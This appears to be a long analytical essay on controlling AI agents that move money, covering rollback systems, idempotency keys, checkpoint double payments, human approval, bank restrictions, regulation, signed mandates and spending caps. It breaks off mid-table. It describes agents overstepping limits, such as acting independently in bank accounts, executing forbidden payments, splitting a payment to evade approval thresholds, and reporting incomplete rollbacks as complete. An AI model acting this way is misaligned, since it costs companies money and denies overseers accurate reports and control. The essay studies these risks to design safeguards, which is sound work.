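| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM (modified) | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
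| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is the closest to a real saga, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC did best but still failed once. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and every other system failed all three runs. They attribute such declines to hallucination, meaning false output from the model, but three runs are too few to confirm this.

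The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain. Perera and colleagues had trouble running the published code, got no reply from its authors and modified it themselves. For one planning task, one of their tables reports that RAC succeeded three times and another reports one success. The results do suggest that a log and a fixed procedure help an agent clean up after a failure, using fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than repeated planning. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits on the hardest scheduling task, it replanned ten times and used 5 million tokens, while RAC needed about 76,000. None of these tasks involved recovering money from someone who could refuse to return it.

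### Tools with no known compensation

When RAC cannot find a compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects and continues. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and defend it with the example of a print function. Nothing can "unprint" a line of text, and an agent that stopped with an error every time it printed something would be useless. They add that no compensation system can help if a tool has side effects and no compensation exists.

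That is true, but RAC could still report to the user that the side effects remain. Suppose a bank gives the agent a tool for sending wire transfers but none for recalling them. The agent sends $48,000, a later step fails and RAC starts its rollback. If RAC finds no compensation for the wire, it treats the payment the same way as printed text. It could then report the rollback as complete while the supplier still has the money. The agent plans its next steps from that report, so it might pay the same bill again by another route.

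A recall tool that often fails would be safer than no recall tool, because when it failed, RAC would pass the error to the user, who would then know to phone the bank.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption in *POLAR*. Their software blocks an action unless it can find a sequence of calls that would undo it, and it gives external side effects a recoverability score of zero. This would stop the wire transfer, but it would also stop an agent from paying any suppliers. In tests on simulated customer-service work, POLAR raised average scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Those scores measure task performance, not the harm prevented, so they show only part of the trade-off.

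A company could avoid both problems by labelling its tools in advance. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. RAC could skip the tools marked as harmless and report any other tool that has no compensation. The print function would no longer cause an error, and the user would learn that nobody had reversed the wire. Wrong labels could still cause either problem, but a company with a dozen payment tools could check them by hand.

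### Idempotency keys and lost replies

Compensation also depends on knowing whether the original action happened. Suppose the agent sends a $48,000 payment and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may not pay at all.

Payment companies commonly prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The receiver stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of making another payment. An agent can therefore retry a request safely, as long as it uses the same key each time. Stripe, a payment processor, also rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed.

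Without a key, the obvious alternative is to check the account before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this cannot always work. Imagine that a request times out at time *t*₀ and consider two possibilities:

- The bank never carries out the request. To get the supplier paid, the agent has to send it again, which it does within some time *T*.
- The request is stuck in a queue, and the bank carries it out after a delay *δ*, at time *t*₀ + *δ*.

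If a payment takes a further time *λ* to appear in the account, and *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the account looks identical in both cases when the agent checks it. An agent that correctly pays again in the first case will therefore also pay again in the second. The original payment then goes through as well, and the supplier receives $96,000.

Waiting longer before checking helps only if the company knows the maximum delay. When Li simulated delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs. The rate was 8% when every service accepted keys, and the agents didn't have to wait.

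This is a problem for RAC, which retries after temporary errors. If a bank's reply times out and the request has no key, the retry can duplicate the payment, which is the kind of error compensation should fix. Li found that adding automatic retries of this kind cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. RAC's search for an alternative tool carries a similar risk. If a wire times out and the agent pays by card instead, no key can prevent a duplicate payment, because the bank and the card company don't check each other's keys.

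### When the agent goes back but the payment stays

The main technical objection to acting first concerns restarts. Agents often work on long tasks, so many frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents, save checkpoints to limit the work lost in a crash. After a crash, the framework restores the last checkpoint and the agent continues from there, but this doesn't reverse any payment made after the checkpoint.

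Framework developers know this and advise users to make tool calls safe to repeat, usually with idempotency keys. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, explain why the advice can fail when the language model generates the key. In the case of the $48,000 payment, the sequence would be:

1. The agent checks the bill, and the framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent generates a random reference for the payment and sends $48,000. The bank pays.
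3. The next tool returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The agent's restored state contains the bill but neither the payment nor its reference.
5. The agent generates a new reference and sends the payment. The bank has never received this reference before, so it pays another $48,000.

Conventional software avoids paying twice after a restart if it resends an identical request. A language model writes the request again, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even at settings meant to remove randomness. A change to the reference is the most damaging, because the bank uses it to recognise a repeated request.

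Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, running the open model Qwen3-32B. They connected it to a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. They placed the checkpoint after the agent had verified the payment but before it paid. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The difference is clear even in such a small test, but the test used one model and a bank that checked only the reference. It also did not measure how often real agents crash between making a payment and saving the next checkpoint.

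Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of related faults in 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph users found that tools ran again when an agent resumed, a problem that a maintainer confirmed and described as hard to fix. CrewAI users reported that whole jobs ran twice and emails were sent again. In n8n, a workflow automation tool, retries caused repeated charges. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding an agent doesn't undo its external effects. Not all of these faults involve checkpoints, and the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But Zheng and colleagues found no framework that ensured each tool call took effect exactly once, so a company cannot assume that its framework does.

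ACRFence proposes a tool of the same name that would record every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record. If only incidental details such as the payment reference had changed, the tool would return the earlier result without paying again. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly chose to start a new line of work.

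Zheng and colleagues have not built it. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge some calls. Some payments would be hard for it to judge. For example, a company may owe the same supplier $48,000 for each of two deliveries. The second payment could look like a repeat, but blocking it would leave a real bill unpaid.

### Identifiers and logs kept outside the model

Supporters of acting first can reply that these failures come from letting the model create the key and storing the only copy in the agent's memory. Li's results support this reply. When every service accepted keys, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In tests where the first request was still in transit, agents reused their original key in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. They changed the key in two retries, and both led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates followed first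 requests that had no key.

Li's agents still had the key in their context when they retried, whereas a checkpoint restore removes it. This probably explains why agents handled keys so well in Li's tests but could fail every time in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Li recommends that the software around the model fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

That software needs a rule for creating the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes this one:

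*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the request, time period)

A hash function turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. A restarted agent that sends the same request in the same time period therefore gets the same key. But if the model writes "Invoice 7731" in the payment note the first time and "Payment for inv. 7731" the second, the keys differ. The key also changes if the retry falls into the next time period. Longer periods reduce that risk, but two genuine payments with the same contents could then share a key, and the bank would make only one of them.

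*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) deals with the wording problem by calculating the key from selected fields. For a supplier payment, a developer could choose the supplier's account number and the bill number and leave out the note. The framework enforces the key for every tool that changes something, and by default returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours. That covers most crashes, but it wouldn't cover an agent that stopped on Friday evening and restarted from its checkpoint on Monday.

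A permanent log can close this gap. Combined with a fixed key, it would work like this:

1. When the company accepts a bill for payment, its accounting software creates a key and stores it with the bill.
2. Before contacting the bank, the software writes the key and the exact request to a log that a checkpoint restore doesn't affect, and marks the payment as pending.
3. It sends the request and logs the bank's reply.
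4. If the agent asks to pay the same bill again after a restart, the software checks the log first. If the payment is complete, it returns the logged reply. If the payment is still pending, it sends the stored request again with the original key.

In the fourth step, the software should send the stored request rather than a new one from the model, because a processor with rules like Stripe's would reject the old key if the model had changed any details.

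This arrangement would prevent the double payments that Zheng and colleagues produced, and it needs no second model to judge what the agent meant. It depends on the bank accepting keys and keeping them for long enough. If the bank doesn't, the company can still use the log to see which payments have an unknown outcome, and a person can ask the bank about them before anyone pays again.

Keys and logs also do nothing about a mistaken decision to pay. Bills 7731 and 7731-A would get different keys, so the agent would pay each exactly once and the log would record both payments accurately.

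## The case for human approval before money moves

An approver who saw bills 7731 and 7731-A side by side could stop the second $48,000 payment, which keys and logs would not prevent. People who want a human to approve every payment argue that some payments cannot be recalled and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the check has to come before the money leaves. Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer." He would let AI inform financial decisions but not execute them without supervision.

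The agent can still read the invoice, match it to a purchase order, look up the supplier's account and fill in the payment. A person only has to decide whether to release it.

### Preparing, approving and releasing a payment

Finance departments divided payments this way long before AI. One employee prepares a payment and another approves it, and neither has permission to do both. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake gets a second look. When an agent is the preparer, the process can work like this:

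1. The agent creates a draft with the supplier's account number, the amount, the date and the bill number. Its login allows it to create drafts but not to release them.
2. The payment software stores the draft as a staged payment, which is complete but waiting. The bank has received nothing, so the company can still delete it.
3. A person compares the draft with the invoice and approves or rejects it.
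4. The software records the approval together with the exact details the person saw.
5. Just before release, the software compares the payment with those details. It sends the payment only if they match, and the approval cannot be used again.

The last two steps tie the approval to one payment. The software can do this with a hash of the details, much like the one used for an idempotency key:

*a* = hash(account number, amount, currency, date, bill number)

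The system calculates the code *a* when the person approves the payment and again at release. If the agent has changed the amount from $48,000 to $84,000 in between, the codes differ and the payment stops. This protects against ordinary faults as well as fraud, because a model that writes the same request twice may not write it identically.

The code should include the account number because a supplier's name doesn't reliably show where the money will go. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents that do construction companies' accounts, describes subcontractors that appear under four identifiers and three spellings in one company's systems. An agent that matches names loosely can pay the wrong one, and an approver who sees only a familiar name would have no reason to object.

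None of this helps if the approver approves a wrong payment. If the clerk approves 7731-A, the details match at release and the supplier receives $48,000 a second time.

### A test in which the correct payment fails

CFAgentBench scores agents partly on whether they prepare transactions without executing them. It simulates the software that a construction finance team uses, including accounting, payroll, email and bank portals. Of its 1,014 task specifications, 278 involve a payment, a payroll run, an electronic signature or an official filing. In those tasks, the agent must prepare the transaction and stop. It fails if it executes the transaction, even if the payee and the amount are right.

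A correct payment still fails if the preparer also released it, because the two jobs are kept separate however able the preparer is. Srivastava writes that "segregation of duties does not disappear because the second employee got smarter". A company that lets good clerks release their own payments has lost the control, however many of those payments are correct.

In one task, the agent finds an invoice for $14,350 among the company's files and confirms that it matches a purchase the company has agreed to. It drafts a bill in the accounting system and an email asking the project manager to approve the bill, then stops without posting the bill or sending the email. The agent's instructions treat sending a request for approval as moving money, so a person has to send the email before the project manager can approve the bill. That seems stricter than necessary to protect the money.

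The grading program compares the company's records before and after each attempt. It gives a zero if the agent makes any forbidden change, even if the agent also does everything the task requires. In one group of tasks, a vendor's insurance certificate has expired, and the agent has to place a hold on the vendor's payments and change nothing else.

CFAgentBench is less clear about what counts as staging a payment. Its description allows an agent to pass if it calls a payment tool and the tool holds the request for approval, but its published grading procedure fails any agent that calls a payment tool. A company would have to decide for itself whether to allow these calls, because companies commonly stage payments by sending them to a bank portal that holds them for a second signature.

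Srivastava has run only a small part of the benchmark so far, testing three models on 40 tasks. In 26 of those tasks, there was a transaction that the agent was not allowed to execute, and no model executed one. All three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Srivastava doesn't claim that the results carry over to the strongest commercial models. The instructions told the agents never to move money and warned them that they would fail if they did. So the result shows that these models can follow an explicit ban, but not whether they would stop without one. A company can avoid relying on the model to follow instructions by giving the agent a login that cannot release payments.

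### What US banks did in October 2026

A login works as a control only if the agent has its own. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026, and some bank customers gave assistants their usernames and passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that this alarmed the banks because an agent using the customer's password looks like the customer to their systems, has the customer's full permissions, and leaves no separate audit trail. Because the preparer and the approver share one login, the bank cannot tell whether a person looked at the payment.

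Several large institutions announced their policies on outside agents within about a week in mid-October. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on 13 October that the bank would not let them act in customer accounts. According to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, he called it "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Charles Schwab and Citigroup announced similar policies on 16 October. Wells Fargo continued to allow access but changed its terms so that customers use agents at their own risk.

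Bank of America comes closest to the view that a person should approve each payment. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that it was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) adds that the bank is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. The bank also wants to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money that an agent has moved.

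Most of these institutions still let outside software read account information. The table combines reports from National Law Review and The Paypers with PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

| Institution | Payments by outside agents | Reading account information |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Allowed through data-sharing services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Blocked | Limited access through some data-sharing services |
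| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Controlled connections in development |
| Bank of America | Restricted while it develops liability rules; wants a human to approve | Allowed through authorised connections |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk | Allowed |

An agent with read-only access can only advise, and the customer has to log in to make any payment. Blocking outside agents is therefore stricter than requiring approval, because the agent cannot prepare a payment for the customer to approve.

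Reports of what agents had done were vaguer than the banks' policies. On 22 October, Axios reported that some banks had detected agents inside customer accounts, and that some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money this way. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block such transactions, and warned against calling them unauthorised when customers had shared their passwords voluntarily. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, but its spokesperson said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

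The numbers Schwab has given are small too. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Schwab blocks the major agents 10 to 20 times a week, though PYMNTS puts the figure at dozens. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* mentions customers locked out of their accounts after their agents made purchases, but gives no specific case or amount. In October, the risk to banks was plausible, but very little harm had been documented. The lack of confirmed losses is only mildly reassuring, because Muse had been available for only weeks and banks were already stopping many attempts.

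The banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's idle cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more. The Paypers cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, called Smart Cash. A sweep normally moves idle money under a standing rule, without asking the customer each time. If Smart Cash works that way, JPMorgan objects less to moving money without approval for each transfer than to other companies' software doing it.

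The security problem is real, but the banks also have a commercial motive for blocking these agents and might have done so anyway. Their restrictions are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous unapproved payments are.

### What regulators say about human review

Regulators have been more cautious about requiring human approval than Moynihan was in recommending it. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks in the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to have a human in the loop but does not specify where. Its existing rules still apply, including one that requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, so a broker that let an agent trade unchecked would have to defend that choice.

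Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* followed this up for FINRA with observations from conversations with firms. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates these observations to 27 January. Ruppert lists agents that the industry is beginning to explore, including some that execute trades "with varying levels of human oversight". The post states that it creates no new requirements.

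The US position on bank payments is less settled. The Paypers reports that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, but private approval of one bank's policy does not require other banks to follow it. It also reports that officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises software to make transactions.

Britain's payment rules come closer to requiring human approval, mostly because they were written on the assumption that only people would make payments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) dates to 6 July. According to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, the review found that the payment rules were designed around a human approving each transaction and do not yet suit agents that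 act on a standing instruction. GoCardless processes recurring payments, so it would gain from a change. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly says that strong customer authentication, which requires British payers to prove their identity in more than one way, was designed for payments that people start themselves and fits badly when an agent makes several for them.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* describes a move from services that people lead to continuous, delegated ones, and doesn't propose that a person approve every payment. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review's aim is for consumers to be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. Under that approach, a person approves a mandate once, and the agent makes any number of payments within it. GoCardless compares this to a Direct Debit, which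 customers set up and then don't actively supervise. The comparison is limited because a Direct Debit pays a known company for a known service, whereas an agent may choose the payee.

*Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reports that Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, urged people not to give agents their account details. MAS is also planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could let agents carry out transactions securely.

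FINRA, the Mills Review and MAS all treat unsupervised agents as a risk, but none of them proposes that a person should approve every payment an agent makes. A company that adopts that rule does so mostly by choice.

### Whether approvers catch the errors

The case for approval depends on the approver noticing that something is wrong. CFAgentBench cannot test this because no person takes part. It counts a staged payment as safe, even though an approver in a real company could miss an error and approve it.

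Approvers are likely to miss some errors. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other information in front of them contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Repetition makes the job harder. If one payment in 200 is wrong, clicking "approve" is nearly always correct. Sufi's bulk approval of AI-suggested ratings is a small example.

The approver also needs something to compare the payment with. Nothing on draft bill 7731-A looks wrong, so even a careful person could approve it. In construction, according to Srivastava, contracts and payment applications often exist only as PDFs in emails and folders, so an approver who checks only the accounting system would miss much of the evidence.

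Adding a second approver helps less if they rely on the first to catch errors. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month and 50 are wrong. An approver who catches 80% of errors leaves 10. A second approver who also catches 80%, working independently, would leave 2. But if the second assumes that the first has checked everything and catches only 20% of what remains, 8 wrong payments still go out. The same can happen with a single approver if the agent marks each draft "verified against purchase order", since the approver may treat the agent as the first check.

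An unreliable approver can still be worth having if the payments are large. The earlier comparison of approval with later correction assumed that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, reviewing a payment saves money when

*d* × *p* × (*c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*) > *r*,

where *p* is again the error rate, *c* the cost of a correction, *q* the share recovered, *L* the amount and *r* the cost of a review. Keep the earlier figures of one wrong payment in 200, $100 per correction and $2 per review. The table shows the share of errors that an approver has to catch for the review to pay for itself.

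| Payment | If the company recovers nothing | If it recovers 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 67% | No share is high enough |
| $48,000 | 0.8% | 8% |

Even a poor approver is worth the $2 cost of reviewing a $48,000 payment. For a $500 payment, the approver has to catch two-thirds of the errors to cover that cost, even if none of the lost money can be recovered. The formula leaves out the cost of delay and of wrongly rejecting good payments, which would raise all of these thresholds. Still, automation bias weakens the case for requiring approval of every small payment much more than the case for requiring approval of large ones.

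A company can measure *d*, the share of wrong drafts an approver catches, by planting wrong drafts among the real ones and counting how many the approver rejects. A block must prevent the planted drafts from being released. The company needs to plant a fair number of them, because if an approver catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Srivastava raises a related objection to judging agents by how much work they complete. An agent that codes 80% of invoices correctly may be worse than no agent, because somebody has to find the wrong 20%. If approvers must redo every invoice to find them, the company has paid for the agent and saved no labour, but if they don't redo the invoices, the errors go through with human approval.

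### Fewer approvals with more information

Supporters of human approval can reply that these problems come from too many approvals, and that people would do better with fewer. PYMNTS reports that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. That is reasonable for someone who buys a few things a week. But The Business Times describes a hypothetical agent that makes thousands of transactions overnight, and hardly anyone would read that many requests.

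Suppose the company with 10,000 monthly payments makes 9,500 payments of $500 and 500 of $48,000, and one in 200 of each is wrong. The errors in the small payments come to $23,750 a month on average, and those in the large ones to $120,000. The company has about 28 hours of approvers' time, which it can use in two ways:

- **Approve everything.** Each payment gets ten seconds. If approvers catch 30% of errors at that speed, they stop about $43,000 of wrong payments.
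- **Approve only the large payments.** Each gets 200 seconds. If approvers catch 80% of errors, they stop $96,000.

The 30% and 80% catch rates are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the quick checks catch 30% of errors, the longer checks stop more mistaken payments by value as long as they catch more than 36%. The result depends more on how errors are split between small and large payments. If small payments were wrong more than eight times as often as large ones, checking every payment would stop more money, even if the longer checks caught 80% of errors.

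The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. The arithmetic shows that concentrating on large payments would be worthwhile if more time and information made approvers even slightly more accurate. Sufi's experience suggests that approving in bulk lets errors through, but it involved one person and no comparison with slower work. The October restrictions don't test the idea, because most of the banks removed the agent's ability to pay instead of comparing ways to approve its payments. A company could run the comparison by planting the same wrong drafts in a quick queue and a slow one.

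If only large payments need approval, an agent can also bypass it by accident. With a $10,000 limit, an agent could pay a $48,000 bill in five instalments of $9,600 without anyone approving them. A monthly limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch this, as long as the software adds up payments by account number rather than by name.

The extra time is useful only if the approver can see the relevant information. For each large payment, the software could show the original invoice, recent payments to the same account, any change in the supplier's bank details and the reason the payment needs approval. For bill 7731-A, the screen would show another $48,000 payment to the same supplier four days earlier, and the approver would have more than three minutes to consider why it was made.

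## The case for limits set by how reversible each action is

A third view gives more weight to whether the company could get the money back than to the amount, which is the main concern of people who would reserve approvers' time for large payments. A $5,000 overpayment to a long-standing supplier will probably return as a credit on the next invoice, but $500 of cryptocurrency sent to the wrong address may never be recovered. People who hold this view would let an agent act alone when somebody can undo its errors, and would set firmer limits on its other actions.

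*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, an essay in the payments newsletter Base Layer, starts from the checks that companies already run, which cover whether a payment is within policy, whether the agent has permission to make it and whether it will go through. They rarely cover whether the company could reverse a mistaken payment.

Zhai and colleagues give a more formal reason to consider reversibility. If an agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, a better model or plan cannot fully correct it, because the harm comes from the action itself. They propose changing the tools so that more actions can be undone, or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

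### Three layers between the agent and the money

Something other than the model has to enforce firm limits. Davidovic and Tourpe assign this job to an authorisation layer, the middle of three layers. The model above it only forms an intent, and the settlement system below it only carries out instructions. Ordinary software in the authorisation layer checks each request against the agent's mandate, the company's limits and legal restrictions such as sanctions lists. It rejects any request that fails or returns it to the agent for revision.

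Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle, not as a description of every existing system. People still set the rules, but the software applies them the same way every time. Reducing the randomness in a model's output is no substitute, because it doesn't guarantee the same decision each time or tie each decision to a rule that a court could interpret.

The software in the authorisation layer can account for reversibility by applying tighter limits to rails without a recall procedure than to rails with one. Davidovic and Tourpe say that agents should not directly execute irreversible transactions without structural safeguards, but they don't work out a policy of this kind.

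They also want a way to interrupt an agent, often called a kill switch, because errors are so hard to reverse after settlement. But a single switch could fail, or an attacker could use it to stop all of a company's payments, so they recommend graduated responses. A company might first freeze payments to new accounts, then suspend one payment rail, and stop everything only if that didn't work.

### Signed mandates

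The authorisation software needs a record of what the user allowed, called a mandate. A company can store mandates in its own settings, but an outside seller can't check them there. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, solves this by attaching a digital signature to each mandate. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if anyone has altered the mandate.

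Google has since released the current version, 0.2, which adds support for payments that an agent makes while the user is away. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the payment specifications.

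AP2 uses a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the firms that process the payment. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says each mandate starts open, meaning it holds only the user's conditions, and closes once there is a specific purchase to authorise.

Suppose a maintenance manager wants 20 filters as soon as the price falls below $45 each. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and a summary of the specification by Eco, a vendor, the purchase would work like this:

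1. The agent repeats back what it understands the manager to want. She confirms it on a screen that the protocol treats as trusted, and proves who she is, for example with a fingerprint.
2. Her approval creates the open mandates, which contain the price condition, a $900 budget and the cards the agent may use. They also contain the agent's public key and an expiry time, which should be as early as the task allows.
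3. The price drops to $44, and the merchant signs a cart of 20 filters for $880.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that cart and that amount, using its own key.
5. The merchant and the payment firms compare the closed mandates with the open ones, and refuse the purchase if it breaks any condition.
6. The card payment goes ahead.

If the manager is at her desk, she approves the final cart herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also provides for receipts and for using the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

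These checks stop the agent from spending $950, however badly it has misread the request. They don't help if the manager approved the wrong filter, since every later check would then enforce her mistake.

AP2 also doesn't move money, so the chance of recovering a payment depends on the rail that carries it. Its designers built it for cards first and plan to add bank transfers, though they already publish a sample for x402, a web payment method that can use digital currency. The manager can make her purchase easier to dispute by allowing only cards. A manufacturer that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would for now have to enforce the agent's mandate in its own software.

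### Caps, holds, delays and test payments

A cap on each payment limits the cost of one mistake, and a daily cap limits the cost of repeating it. On some blockchains, the company can build both caps into the wallet. Davidovic and Tourpe describe programmable wallets that enforce spending limits, restrict how quickly payments can follow one another and block payments to unapproved recipients.

A list of approved payees stops the agent from paying a stranger. For bank transfers, the list should contain account numbers. For digital currency, the address alone may not be enough. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* gives the example of an agent that pays a contractor in USDC, a currency designed to be worth one dollar. The agent sends the payment to the right address but on the wrong blockchain, where the contractor has no access to that address. Every check passes because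 the amount is normal, the address is on the list and a trial run of the transaction succeeds. For digital currency, the list should therefore approve each payee as a combination of address, blockchain and currency.

Authorisation holds make card purchases easier to reverse before the merchant takes the money. The merchant asks the card issuer to reserve the amount, which reduces what the cardholder can spend but doesn't yet transfer anything. The merchant takes the money later, often when it ships the goods, in a step called capture. If an agent orders $600 of the wrong parts and someone notices before capture, the merchant can cancel the hold without a refund. The buyer still needs the merchant's cooperation, and an unused hold may take some days to expire.

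Delayed release lets a company cancel a mistaken payment without anyone else's cooperation. Its software holds each payment for a period such as a day before sending it to the bank, and anyone who spots an error in that time can delete the payment. Unlike a staged payment, a delayed payment goes out without approval if nobody objects. The method works even on an instant rail, because the payment has not yet reached the commit point. A supplier that allows 30 days for payment will hardly notice an extra day. However, the delay helps only if someone checks the queue.

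A company can also have its agent start with a very small payment, which the essay calls "progressive commitment". The agent sends a dollar, waits for the recipient to confirm it through a separate trusted channel, and only then sends the rest. In the USDC example, this would reduce the loss to a dollar.

The essay's author concedes that a badly designed test can create false confidence. For example, a one-dollar test payment before paying bill 7731-A would reach the supplier and show that the account was right, but not whether the company owed a second $48,000.

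### A policy for one accounts-payable agent

Suppose the manufacturer wants to let its agent pay bills alone without risking more than a fixed loss on each rail. Let *B* be the loss it will accept, *D* the number of working days before somebody stops a repeated error, and *q* the share of the money it recovers. The daily cap *C* is then

*C* = *B* ÷ (*D* × (1 − *q*)).

The company expects to find a repeated error within five working days. It assumes it will recover 80% of wrong payments on a recallable rail, where the rules let a sender ask for money back within a set time, and nothing on the other two. It accepts losses of $20,000, $8,000 and $2,000 on the three rails, roughly in line with how much it uses each one.

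| Rail | Cap per payment | Cap per day | Most the agent can send wrongly in five days | Loss after assumed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recallable bank transfer | $5,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Instant bank transfer | $800 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Blockchain | $100 | $400 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Within these caps, the agent may pay alone under four further conditions:

- The account is on the approved list, and a person handles every addition or change to that list.
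- Each recallable payment waits until the next working day before release.
- The first blockchain payment to any supplier is $1, and the supplier confirms it by phone, on a number already on file.
- The agent pays no more than $10,000 a month to any one account.

Anything else goes to a person. Fixed rules also choose the rail, picking the most recallable one that the supplier accepts.

The second $48,000 payment exceeds every cap, so a person reviews it. If the duplicate bill were for $4,000, the agent could pay it without review by recallable transfer. That would be a reasonable risk with a regular supplier, and the company could lose at most $4,000 on that payment.

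The caps are most dependable for payments that are hardest to recover. On the blockchain, the $2,000 limit depends only on the company's own software and on finding the error within five days. On the recallable rail, the $20,000 figure also depends on other people returning money. If the company recovered only half, it would lose $50,000, and if a fraudster withdrew all the money, the loss could reach $100,000.

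These limits also restrict many correct payments. The company that makes 9,500 payments of $500 a month sends about 450 each working day, worth around $226,000. A $20,000 cap would let the agent send 40 of them on its own. Raising the cap to cover them all would put $226,000 at risk over five days, even with 80% recovery. If the company found errors within one day, the figure would fall to about $45,000. Faster detection may therefore expand what an agent can do on its own more than a better recall procedure would.

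### Ratings of reversibility

The policy depends heavily on the 80% recovery figure, which is an assumption. Researchers have tried to assess reversibility more rigorously, but mostly by classifying tools rather than counting how often people recovered money.

The simplest measure is the reversibility ratio that Zhai and colleagues propose. For a given task, it is

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact undo) ÷ all tools available.

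Suppose an agent has four tools for reading records, two for creating and deleting drafts, one for emailing suppliers and one for sending final wires. Its ratio is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Adding four more reading tools would raise the ratio to 0.83, but a mistaken wire would cost just as much. Zhai and colleagues also infer from the ratio that at least a quarter of such an agent's steps will have effects that are hard to change, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

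The ratio was designed for users who change their instructions partway through a task. The method tested in 1,008 runs with simulated tools went back only as far as the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instructions. It matched the quality of starting again while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps. This result is useful for an agent organising a trip, but it does little to help decide how large a payment to allow.

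Waghmare and Sufi rate individual tools on five levels and suggest a policy for each level. The table applies the levels to accounts payable.

| Level | What the company can do about an error | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
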